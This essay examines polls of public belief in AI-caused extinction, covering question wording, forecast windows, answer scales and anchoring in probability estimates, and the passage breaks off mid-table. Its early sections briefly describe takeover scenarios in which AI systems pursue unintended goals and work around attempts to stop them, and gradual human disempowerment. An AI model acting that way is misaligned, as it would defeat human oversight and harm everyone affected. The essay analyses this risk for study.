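# Public expectation of catastrophe from AI: how likely people think it is, and how soon

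## What are people judging when they say an AI catastrophe is near?

Polls about AI catastrophe ask quite different questions, which call for different judgements, so their answers don't all measure how near people think a catastrophe is. Some researchers and company heads fear that AI systems far more capable than today's could one day kill everyone, or leave humanity alive but with no say over its own future. In May 2023 hundreds of them, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters had by then begun asking the public about the same fear, and they have continued to do so.

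A voter can tell a pollster that AI will likely wipe out humanity, tick "somewhat concerned" on the next question, and vote on prices and health care in November without contradicting herself. Her first answer was about probability, with no particular year in mind, and her second was mostly about a feeling. Her vote depends on what she thinks this election can change. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes many voters who call extinction by AI likely but leave AI off their list of two top issues. The "don't care" in the title is one interpretation, but these voters may care a great deal and think the danger is decades off, or doubt that any candidate would do much about it.

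Such a voter could also be imagining any of several ways the end might come about. Somebody could deliberately use AI to do mass harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or crippling essential infrastructure. People could lose control of AI systems that plan and act by themselves, if those systems pursue goals their makers never intended and work around attempts to stop them. Or people could hand over so many decisions, each for a sensible-looking reason, that humanity permanently loses any real influence over its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an AI catastrophe does not require a machine that is conscious or hates anybody.

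Few respondents get to say which of these they mean. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters did ask people whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Neither option covers the gradual route, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) treats as a separate kind of danger, "accumulative" rather than "decisive".

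### Five judgements

**Plausibility** is whether a person can see how an event could happen. The Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a good way to measure it. The Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of this risk, asked people to list three events "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", and counted those who named AI without a prompt. (It also asked them to list the events in order of probability, but a person can rank three events and think all of them remote.) In 2023 the polling company YouGov included "impossible" as an answer when it asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and then asked only the people who had not chosen it how concerned they were.

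Agreeing that a danger is plausible commits a person to rather little. The Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, and gave weapons development and blackmail as examples. A respondent could say yes while thinking only of one user being blackmailed.

**Probability** is a separate matter, and being able to picture a thing is a poor guide to it. Sienicki and Sienicki set out an illustrative sequence that runs from an AI hazard to the permanent ruin of humanity. The hazard has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, the means of survival or recovery fail as well, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step, they insist, needs its own argument. A person can find every one of the six easy to imagine and still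 think the whole unlikely: if each had an even chance once the step before it had happened, the full sequence would have a chance of about 1.6 percent. (The even chances are only for illustration. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, and they point out that some steps may happen together and that blocking one route can leave others open.)

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience of a talk at Harvard, "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction", or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. People chose among seven bands, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent, and had to assume that AI companies would go on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A listener who fully expects governments to step in could therefore give a high answer to this question and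 a much lower one to a question without that assumption.

"Near" seems to be a judgement about **timing**. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) described two kinds of future AI, one as good as skilled human experts and one far beyond the best of them, and then asked respondents a typical timing question: "When do you think the following will be developed?" The answers ran from "already exists" through a series of year ranges to "more than 20 years" and "never". They show when people expect the technology but not when they expect any harm, since a cheerful respondent can answer "1-2 years" as easily as a frightened one.

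**Severity** is how bad the event would be if it happened. The research organisation GovAI measured it separately from probability. In the questionnaire in its *Appendix B*, GovAI asked how likely each of a series of global risks was, including "harmful consequences of artificial intelligence", and then what "the size of the negative impact" would be, on a five-step scale from minimal to catastrophic. Someone can rate a harm as catastrophic but very unlikely, or as minor but nearly certain, so neither answer can be inferred from the other. GovAI left respondents to decide what "catastrophic" meant.

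**Priority** is how much attention or effort the danger deserves, compared with other things. Kestin and Soares asked people how far they agreed with the 2023 statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. People could agree without giving up another priority. The poll that Jain discusses allowed only two top issues, so choosing AI meant leaving out another issue. An answer to one question is therefore weak evidence about the other, and people can consistently agree with the statement but name the cost of living as a top issue instead of AI.

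The last and most familiar kind of question is about concern. YouGov's *Survey* (2026) asked people how concerned they were, if at all, "about the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause the end" of the human race. Concern probably has several sources. A person may report it because the event seems probable, because it would be so terrible that even a slim chance is upsetting, or because it has been in the news. Concern does not simply follow probability. In YouGov's 2023 poll, an "act of God" ranked above AI as a likely end of humanity but below it as a cause for concern.

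### How bad is a catastrophe?

The word "catastrophe" covers disasters of very different sizes. The meaning that best suits the public argument is an event that kills a large share of humanity. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest that brought together subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions), defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the contest, says it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

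Other studies set a much lower threshold. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, told their panel of experts that a catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. The tournament's threshold is about eight hundred times higher in lives, and an event could meet the panel's without killing anyone, so an expert could consistently give the panel's "catastrophe" a fairly high probability and the tournament's a tiny one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not be equivalent to one another (a lasting authoritarian takeover might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than 1 million). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets its threshold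 at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. GovAI told its respondents that a "global risk" was one that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's people, whereas the tournament's threshold requires that share to die.

Extinction means the death of all human beings, though some studies also count the death of nearly all. Predicting extinction is a much stronger claim than predicting catastrophe. People live in many places and very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would survive and adapt.

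An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's future prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki count the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation as an existential outcome even if people stay alive and prosperous. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise treats the permanent, unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, though it grants that this is open to question. A disaster that killed a third of humanity, however, would not be existential if the survivors could recover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classes existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones, but this works only because its definition of catastrophe includes disruption as well as deaths. If catastrophe means mass death, the two categories overlap but neither contains the other.

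Another distinction is between ordinary risks and tail risks. An ordinary risk is a frequent harm with a known rate, such as road deaths, which statisticians can predict fairly well from last year's count. A tail risk is an unlikely outcome far worse than the usual ones, and there may be no past cases to count. AI poses both kinds. Deepfake fraud already hurts people every day, while extinction would be about as extreme as an outcome can get. Saeri and colleagues had experts spread their probability for each AI risk over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, which at least keeps estimates of everyday harm separate from estimates of extreme harm.

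### By when?

A probability of extinction by AI has a definite meaning only if it comes with a time span, called the forecast window, such as "within ten years" or "by 2100". Widening the window can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged, because an extinction within ten years is also an extinction within a hundred. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2 percent chance of extinction by AI in the next ten years and, if humanity survives those, a 20 percent chance in the ninety years after. She would answer 2 percent to a ten-year question and about 22 percent (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20) to a hundred-year question. A reader who saw the two figures in separate news stories might think that she had changed her mind, or that the figures came from people who disagreed.

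Answers are even harder to interpret when the question gives no time window. A small risk that never shrinks will almost certainly lead to catastrophe eventually, so someone who expects nothing bad for centuries could still sincerely answer "likely". GovAI specified ten years. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* has estimates for both ten and fifty years, and YouGov in 2023 asked about the end of humanity from any cause over the next 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years. But Kestin and Soares gave no window in their probability question, so we can't tell from the answers whether audience members were thinking of their own lifetimes or of all future time.

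"Near" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to at least three dates: when a dangerous capability arrives, when harm occurs, or when prevention becomes impossible. If an asteroid were on course for Earth, the last day a rocket could deflect it would come well before the impact, and that day would matter more to anyone deciding what to do.

Bryson Gillette's question is about the arrival of a capability. Whether harm follows, and how fast, also depends on things such as what people let the system do and which safeguards surround it. A respondent can therefore expect superhuman AI within five years and no disaster ever. Misuse might cause a disaster before superhuman AI arrives, since a more limited system could be enough. If humans lose influence gradually, the harm may have no exact date, and people may recognise only afterwards the period in which it happened.

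The point at which prevention becomes impossible is the hardest of the three to determine, and none of the survey questions quoted above covers it. Sienicki and Sienicki come closest to addressing it. They define the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control as G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where t is time. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed measure, that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula therefore cannot be used to predict a date, but it shows why a person might call the danger imminent while expecting no deaths for twenty years, if she thinks the chance to keep control will be gone in three. A listener who thinks "imminent" refers to the deaths will mistake this for a much more extreme prediction, and will conclude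 that it was false when three years pass without them.

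## How many people expect AI to destroy humanity?

Polls from mid-September to mid-October 2026 found that 63, 73 and 33 percent of Americans saw AI as a danger to humanity's survival. The pollsters asked different questions, and they or the journalists who reported the results combined the answers in different ways. Opinion itself is unlikely to have swung by forty points in a month.

The 63 percent comes from a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the three answers that make up that total, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) gives the other end of the scale. The 73 percent comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll. The 33 percent, the newest figure, comes from a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's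 *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

The table below lists these three polls and five others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers a poll from the same September, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* covers one that YouGov ran for Yahoo a year earlier. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people picked causes of extinction from a list, whereas the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to come up with their own.

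| Poll | Reported by | Dates and sample | Question (exact words in quotation marks) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 US adults | How much risk there is of human extinction due to the growth of AI | "High risk" 33% |
| Quinnipiac | Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
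| CBS News | CBS News | Reported 18 September 2026; Americans | Whether people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
| Politico/Public First | The Express Tribune and Landymore | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | "Almost certain" 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Existential Risk Observatory | August 2026; 300 US adults | Three events "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years" | 34% named AI |
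| Yahoo/YouGov | Android Central | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | Somewhat or very likely 53% |
| YouGov, list of causes | YouGov | 14–16 August 2025; 1,128 US adult citizens | Up to three causes "most likely to cause human extinction" | 16% chose robots or AI |
| YouGov, concern | YouGov | 27–30 June 2025; 1,112 US adult citizens | How concerned people are about AI causing the end of the human race | Very 16%, somewhat 27% |

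### What goes into the headline figures

Politico's 63 percent (which news reports rounded up to "about two-thirds") includes everyone who chose "moderate risk", the most common answer. Someone who put the chance of human extinction at one in twenty might well call that moderate, since one in twenty is high for an event that serious. Without the "moderate risk" answers, the total falls to 37 percent. Landymore reports that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15 percent or so presumably didn't know.

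"63 percent say AI could destroy humanity" is a fair headline as long as readers don't take it to mean that 63 percent expect this to happen. Only the 17 percent who called it almost certain clearly expect it, and even they gave no date.

The ABC poll is a useful check because Ipsos uses a probability-based panel, whose members are drawn at random, whereas anybody can sign up for an opt-in panel such as YouGov's. A third of respondents saw a "high risk" of human extinction, close to the 37 percent who chose the top two answers in Politico's poll. Ipsos also asked about four other dangers, and more people saw a "high risk" of each: hacking of secure computer systems (73 percent), the loss of many jobs (65 percent), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62 percent) and greater inequality (54 percent). Some respondents may have rated the risk of extinction lower because they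 were comparing it with dangers such as hacking. Still, about as many people saw a high risk of extinction as saw "a big chance" that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34 percent).

Quinnipiac's question was the easiest of the three to say yes to, because respondents had only to be somewhat concerned that future systems *could potentially threaten* survival. A person can be somewhat concerned about a house fire without expecting one. Thirty-eight percent of respondents were very concerned.

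The figures of 37, 33 and 38 percent measure different things, so their similarity could be a coincidence, and nobody knows whether they represent the same sort of people. They may still mean that rather more than a third of Americans firmly hold a fear of this kind, while others hold it less firmly, depending on how the question is worded. In YouGov's poll of June 2025, only 16 percent were very concerned. Probably opinion changed to some extent over fifteen months, and people are also more easily very concerned about something that "could potentially threaten human survival" than about something that would "cause the end of the human race".

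Yahoo's 53 percent, the share who called it likely that AI *will* destroy humanity, is the most alarming figure in the table if taken literally, but the same people's other answers give reason to doubt that reading. According to Android Central, 61 percent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63 percent said the same of AI becoming so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of the sample must have called both likely, although it is hard to see how both could come true. Some may have used "somewhat likely" to mean "that could well happen", which a person can coherently say of two incompatible futures. Others may just have tended to agree with each statement, as people often do in polls.

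By the same arithmetic, at least 14 percent thought it likely that AI will never outdo human intelligence and also likely that it will destroy humanity. The two views are consistent if these people had misuse of AI in mind.

The Yahoo result is a poor guide to how people answer other questions. Jain reports that 27 percent of registered voters polled in the early summer of 2026 said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, about half of Yahoo's figure.

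The answer scale can matter as much as the question. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls updated until January 2024, includes two YouGov polls from 2023 with very different results. In April, 46 percent of Americans said they were concerned about AI causing human extinction. In July, 76 percent of voters were at least somewhat concerned about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race, in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI. The July answers were "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all", so three of the four counted as concern, and mildly sceptical people who would have preferred "not very" had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". The samples also differed, and opinion may have moved in three months, but the missing answer may well explain much of the thirty-point gap.

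### With a prompt and without one

All the questions so far asked people directly about an AI catastrophe, so the answers are little evidence of whether people already had the idea in mind. The Observatory's open question provides better evidence. The share of people who named AI among their three possible causes of extinction rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in August 2026.

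Each survey had 300 participants, so the latest rise is from about 72 people to about 102. Chance alone would fairly rarely produce a ten-point difference between two random samples of Americans this size (the margin of error on the difference is around seven points). But these samples were not random. The Observatory recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies for money, and its users may well hear more about AI than other Americans do. If Prolific's users have changed since 2022, part of the trend could reflect that change rather than a shift in opinion across the country.

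The coding is also rough. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI but "technology" doesn't, so the Existential Risk Observatory may miss some people who meant AI and include some who were thinking of a computer failure. The Observatory is also an advocacy group that wants awareness to rise. It acknowledges most of these problems, and adds that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other. It doesn't consider the 34 percent very meaningful on its own and puts more weight on whether the figure is rising or falling, which seems reasonable.

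Readers of the December 2025 results also objected that a person might know the argument that AI could cause human extinction well and still leave AI out because three other dangers seem likelier. The Existential Risk Observatory accepted the point but doubted that it mattered much, reasoning that most people find human extinction almost absurd and hardly anyone has three other serious candidates in mind.

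YouGov's results suggest that reply is too hasty. When Americans were given a list of eleven causes, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change, 26 percent a pandemic and 22 percent an asteroid, compared with 16 percent for AI. Those who gave an answer picked about 2.3 causes on average. People name more causes when they are given a list, but the Observatory would still count a well-informed respondent as unaware if she wrote "nuclear war, climate change, pandemic" on its form, which would be an ordinary answer.

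YouGov's list surprisingly produced a lower figure for AI than the Observatory got without one four months later. This is surprising because naming an option usually makes people more likely to choose it. But the list also reminded people of other threats, and YouGov asked for the "most likely" causes, while the Observatory asked for events that "could potentially" destroy humanity. The two surveys also had different respondents, and the available figures aren't enough to separate these explanations.

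YouGov's 2025 polls of Americans allow a cleaner comparison. In June, 43 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race. In August, 16 percent put AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction, and in October 53 percent said AI was likely to destroy humanity. I doubt that beliefs fell by more than half in seven weeks and then tripled in ten. It seems more plausible that many people agree to a fear of AI when a pollster raises it, but think of nuclear war first when they have to choose among ways for the world to end.

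### Has the fear grown?

Yahoo and Politico asked different questions, so the difference between Yahoo's 53 percent and Politico's 63 percent a year later can't be read as a ten-point rise.

Earlier polls also produced high figures. AI Impacts lists a 2017 Morning Consult poll in which 50 percent agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In May 2023, Reuters and Ipsos found that 61 percent thought AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it would risk humankind's future". Business Insider reported this as 61 percent saying that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity", omitting the word "could".

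Repeated questions are a better guide. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55 percent of Americans were worried about AI as an existential threat and 44 percent were not. An older survey on the list, apparently from before 2017, used the same set of items and found 44 percent worried and 55 percent not worried. That suggests worry had really increased by early 2023, a couple of months after the release of ChatGPT.

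YouGov asked adults several times between April 2023 and June 2025 how concerned they were that AI could destroy humanity. In April 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were concerned. In November 2023, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reported 18, 25, 24, 23 and 11 percent for its five answers. The published figures have no labels, but if they follow the usual order from "very concerned" to "not sure", 43 percent were concerned. The share was down to 36 percent by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov found 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June.

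Concern fell by ten points and then rose by six. The fall is fairly reliable because the first sample was large. The rise is less certain, because June's margin of error was about four points and March's was probably similar, so a six-point change is only just larger than chance could produce. The 2025 polls also covered only adult citizens. The final figure was slightly below the first, even though AI systems had improved greatly over the two years and received constant press coverage.

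Yet the Observatory's figure rose at every reading in that period and afterwards. The two series needn't conflict, because seeing AI as a way humanity could end is a judgement about plausibility. A person can form that judgement from the news while becoming less anxious, perhaps because she now uses a chatbot every day, mostly for help with emails.

YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens a similar question between 18 February and 1 March 2026, and 41 percent were concerned about "a technology" causing the end of the human race. Since AI is a technology, anyone worried about AI should have said yes, so the figure could mean that concern about AI had not risen since the previous June. But some people who worry about AI may not think of it when they read "technology", so it would be wrong to add this poll to the series.

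The Observatory's jump between December and August came later, and its author suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems contributed to it.

### Party, age and country

In the autumn of 2026, Democrats were more fearful than Republicans, though the size of the gap varied by poll. The gap on extinction was widest in the ABC poll, where 40 percent of Democrats, 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters.

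*Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, breaks the Politico answers down further. The most pessimistic answer, that the destruction of humanity is almost certain, was equally common among Harris and Trump voters, at 17 percent each. Similar shares chose "moderate" (29 percent of Harris voters and 27 percent of Trump voters). Nearly all of the difference was in "significant risk", which 26 percent of Harris voters and 17 percent of Trump voters chose.

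This pattern may be recent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, Trump's voters were more worried than Joe Biden's, by 70 percent to 60 percent, Business Insider reported. When YouGov offered its list in August 2025, 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats chose AI, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Democrats also had less room for AI among their three choices, because 56 percent of them chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. The parties may have swapped places since 2023. President Trump now calls warnings about AI a "hoax", and some of his supporters may have taken their view from him. But the swap is a guess, because no pollster seems to have asked both parties the same question in 2023 and 2026.

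The pattern by age is more consistent, with younger people more afraid. Among adults under 30, 21 percent chose AI from YouGov's list, compared with 11 percent of those 65 and over. An October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), also found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over.

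Young people's greater worry about AI may partly reflect greater worry about the end of the world in general. In April 2023, YouGov found that 62 percent of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about the possible end of the human race, compared with 29 percent of people 65 and over. Young people were also much more likely than old people to choose climate change from the list in 2025.

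People who say they know a lot about AI also worry more. In the YouGov poll of late 2024, 49 percent of those who claimed to know a great deal about it were concerned about human extinction, compared with 36 percent overall. This comparison is uncertain because respondents rated their own knowledge, and young people were more likely to rate theirs highly. In August 2025, 34 percent of adults under 30 said they understood what AI is "a great deal", compared with 5 percent of people 65 and over. Age could therefore explain part of the difference in concern. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43 percent were concerned about a technology ending the human race, only two points more than the public as a whole.

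These polls surveyed only Americans, so they don't show what people in other countries expect. GovAI surveyed Europeans too in a study from early 2023, but the result AI Impacts lists is that 91 percent agreed AI needs careful management, and someone with no fear of extinction could easily agree with that.

### People or machines?

The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 asked Americans whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent said humans and 33 percent said AI agents. Another 12 percent had no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen.

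Because Quinnipiac made people pick one fear, anyone who feared both autonomous AI and terrorists, but terrorists slightly more, was counted in the 52 percent and not the 33 percent. CBS News, which does not force a choice between the two fears, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to do harm. The Los Angeles Times reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, so concern about losing control clearly extends beyond the third who picked it in Quinnipiac's poll.

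"Harm to humanity" also doesn't have to mean extinction. A respondent thinking of hackers or fraud could reasonably choose the human option, and more than twice as many people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems as saw a high risk of extinction. That poll also comes closest to measuring the gradual danger that Quinnipiac's two options leave out. In it, 62 percent saw a high risk of people becoming unable to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. However, most of them were probably thinking of individuals who rely on a chatbot, not of humanity losing control over its future.

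## Why does the same public give such different probabilities?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put some questions from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to 912 college graduates. Most came from the UK and the US, according to an account Bridget Williams wrote with the Institute. Their median (middle) answers were a 5 percent chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100 and a 2 percent chance that AI causes its extinction by then. In a follow-up survey, the Institute asked the same sample about the same risks in a different way, and the medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI.

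The first figure fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, by a factor of 750,000. The figure for AI fell from 1 in 50 by a factor of 600,000. Both falls are close to six orders of magnitude (a factor of one million).

The original survey asked people for the chance of human extinction as a percentage, and the typical answer was 5%. The follow-up asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" after reading ten examples of events with known odds. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The typical answer was then below 1 in 10 million.

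Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, discusses the result in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The public's percentages looked reasonable at first because they fell between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters (1 percent for extinction from any cause, 0.38 percent for AI) and those of its subject experts (6 and 3 percent). Karger wondered whether the Institute could have asked random people on the internet instead. After the follow-up, he concluded that if people who give roughly the experts' numbers lower them this much after reading a short list of rare events, the experts' numbers should be re-examined too.

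### What could move an answer that far

One possible cause is the percentage scale. People tend to stay close to the numbers they have in view, which psychologists call anchoring, and most percentages in daily life, such as the chance of rain, lie between 1 and 99. One percent then feels like the bottom of the scale. Anyone who wants to go lower has to write a decimal, such as 0.0003 percent for the odds of a lightning death. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that for chances below 1 percent, frequencies such as "5 in every 10,000 people" may serve readers better because they avoid decimals. If this explanation is right, the graduates' 2 percent was largely a way of writing "very unlikely".

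The examples could equally have pulled the answers down, because someone who has just read about lightning and future presidents has a strong hint that the researchers expect a very low probability. When the Institute later tried a version without the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thinks they may be badly calibrated, or they may be using the bottom of the list to say that the risk is tiny. In the second case, they believe the risk is about as unlikely as anything you can name, but have no particular number in mind.

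Or perhaps people have no feel for small numbers. Karger suspects that many who write a low percentage couldn't explain how 2 percent differs from 1 in 300,000. He retells a story about Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. A New York Times interviewer asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, and she said she had to be an optimist. Asked whether that meant no chance, she said maybe 15 percent. That is startlingly high for an optimist's estimate that everybody will die, though it would be fairly low for most purposes.

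*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns against asking readers to compare "1 in 500" with "1 in 700", because some think the bigger number means the bigger risk. Respondents who have to fill in the X in "1 in X" might make the same mistake and type a very large number to express a very large danger, but we can't tell from the medians how many did.

### An experiment that would tell these apart

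The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its result fits both kinds of anchoring equally well. To separate them, researchers would need to randomly assign people to four groups. The table shows the median for extinction by AI that each explanation predicts if only that explanation is true.

| How people answer | Rare examples first? | If the percentage scale keeps answers high | If the examples pull answers down |
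|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | No | About 2% | About 2% |
| Percentage | Yes, written as percentages | About 2% | Tiny |
| "1 in X" | No | Tiny | About 1 in 50 |
| "1 in X" | Yes | Tiny | Tiny |

The Institute's two surveys correspond to the top and bottom rows, where the two explanations predict the same answers. Only results for the middle rows could distinguish between them. If the answers in both middle rows fell between those in the top and bottom rows, both causes would be at work. Random assignment also matters, because the graduates answered twice, and a person who is asked the same question again, this time with a list of very small probabilities, may well conclude that her first answer was too high.

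The effect of difficulty with small numbers is harder to isolate, because it would make people easier to anchor in either direction. Questions with known answers would help, such as the chance that a bee or wasp sting kills an American in a given year. If the examples teach people how small numbers work, their answers to such questions should become more accurate. If the examples only lower people's answers, they will also underestimate things that happen to one person in fifty.

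Karger told 80,000 Hours about an experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that used events with known rates to compare ways of asking for probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods produced more accurate answers, though he wasn't sure the finding would hold up. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later review of the tournament's short-term questions, lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work. Even if one method clearly did best, extinction has no known rate, so researchers would have to assume that a method that works for bee stings also works for human extinction.

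The trimmed list is the best clue so far, and it suggests that the examples changed at least some people's answers. No one knows how much the percentage scale had already raised those answers.

### When a few high answers move the average

A single survey with a single format can also produce quite different headlines, depending on which figure is reported. In early June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, Rethink Priorities asked US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2023) used 2,407 people's answers to estimate how the whole adult population would respond. The estimated mean was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent and the most common answer was about 1 percent. About 13 percent of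 adults would answer exactly zero.

Ten imaginary people are enough to reproduce this pattern. Suppose they answer 0, 1, 1, 1, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 80 percent. The mean is about 26, the median is 15 (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers), and the most common answer is 1. The three highest answers make up about three-quarters of the total. If those three people had each said 30 instead, the mean would have dropped to about 15 and the median would have stayed the same.

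A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that Americans on average see a one-in-four chance of extinction or that the most common answer is 1 percent. The mean is useful for counting every person's probability in full, including the extreme ones, but the median better describes a typical respondent. Jamie E and David_Moss recommend showing the spread of answers, and they caution that people may not grasp what the probability they write down implies. In the same poll, 68 percent said they worried about AI's negative effects in daily life only a little or not at all.

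Comparing the mean from one survey with the median from another can exaggerate the difference between them. Rethink Priorities' mean of 26 percent is thirteen times the tournament graduates' median of 2 percent, but its median is 15 percent. The medians still differ widely, even though both surveys recruited on Prolific, asked for percentages and used the year 2100. The graduates were better educated than the average American, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT. Rethink Priorities' respondents also had to judge the extinction statement in the same survey, which could have made the danger seem more credible to them. Nobody knows how much each of these differences contributed.

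The imaginary person who answered 50 percent may have meant "I have no idea", which is what "fifty-fifty" often means in ordinary speech. A form that accepts only numbers may have given her no better way to say so. If that is what she meant, her answer isn't a probability and shouldn't be included in the average. Without it, the median of the remaining nine answers falls from 15 to 10 and the mean from about 26 to about 24. But a researcher can't delete every 50, because some people do think the chances are even. The obvious remedy is to ask people who answer 50 whether they meant "equally likely" or "I don't know".

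Pollsters can ask for words instead of numbers, as Rethink Priorities did in April 2023. It estimated that 66 percent of Americans would call extinction by AI within ten years "not at all likely", and that 46 percent would say the same about fifty years. In June, half the public gave a probability of 15 percent or less. The June question covered about 77 years, which would tend to raise the answers, but the longer window probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Unless opinion shifted a lot in two months, some people who would call extinction "not at all likely" must also be willing to write 5 or even 10 percent when a form asks for a number. This makes Khan's optimistic 15 percent easier to understand.

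Answers given in words, such as "moderate risk" in Politico's poll, are hard for readers to convert into probabilities. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, pointed out that a "high" risk from AI might mean 2, 40 or 80 percent.

### Specialists are affected too

People who work with probabilities for a living also struggle to put numbers on rare events. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking specialists in oesophageal cancer to mark each probability on a line labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt uncomfortable because the line gave them so little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks in a visually pleasing way. Asking them to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics didn't help much, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and they had trouble imagining so many.

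AI researchers' answers about extinction also depend on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. Each researcher saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all of them also answered a more general question. They were asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

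| What the question asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
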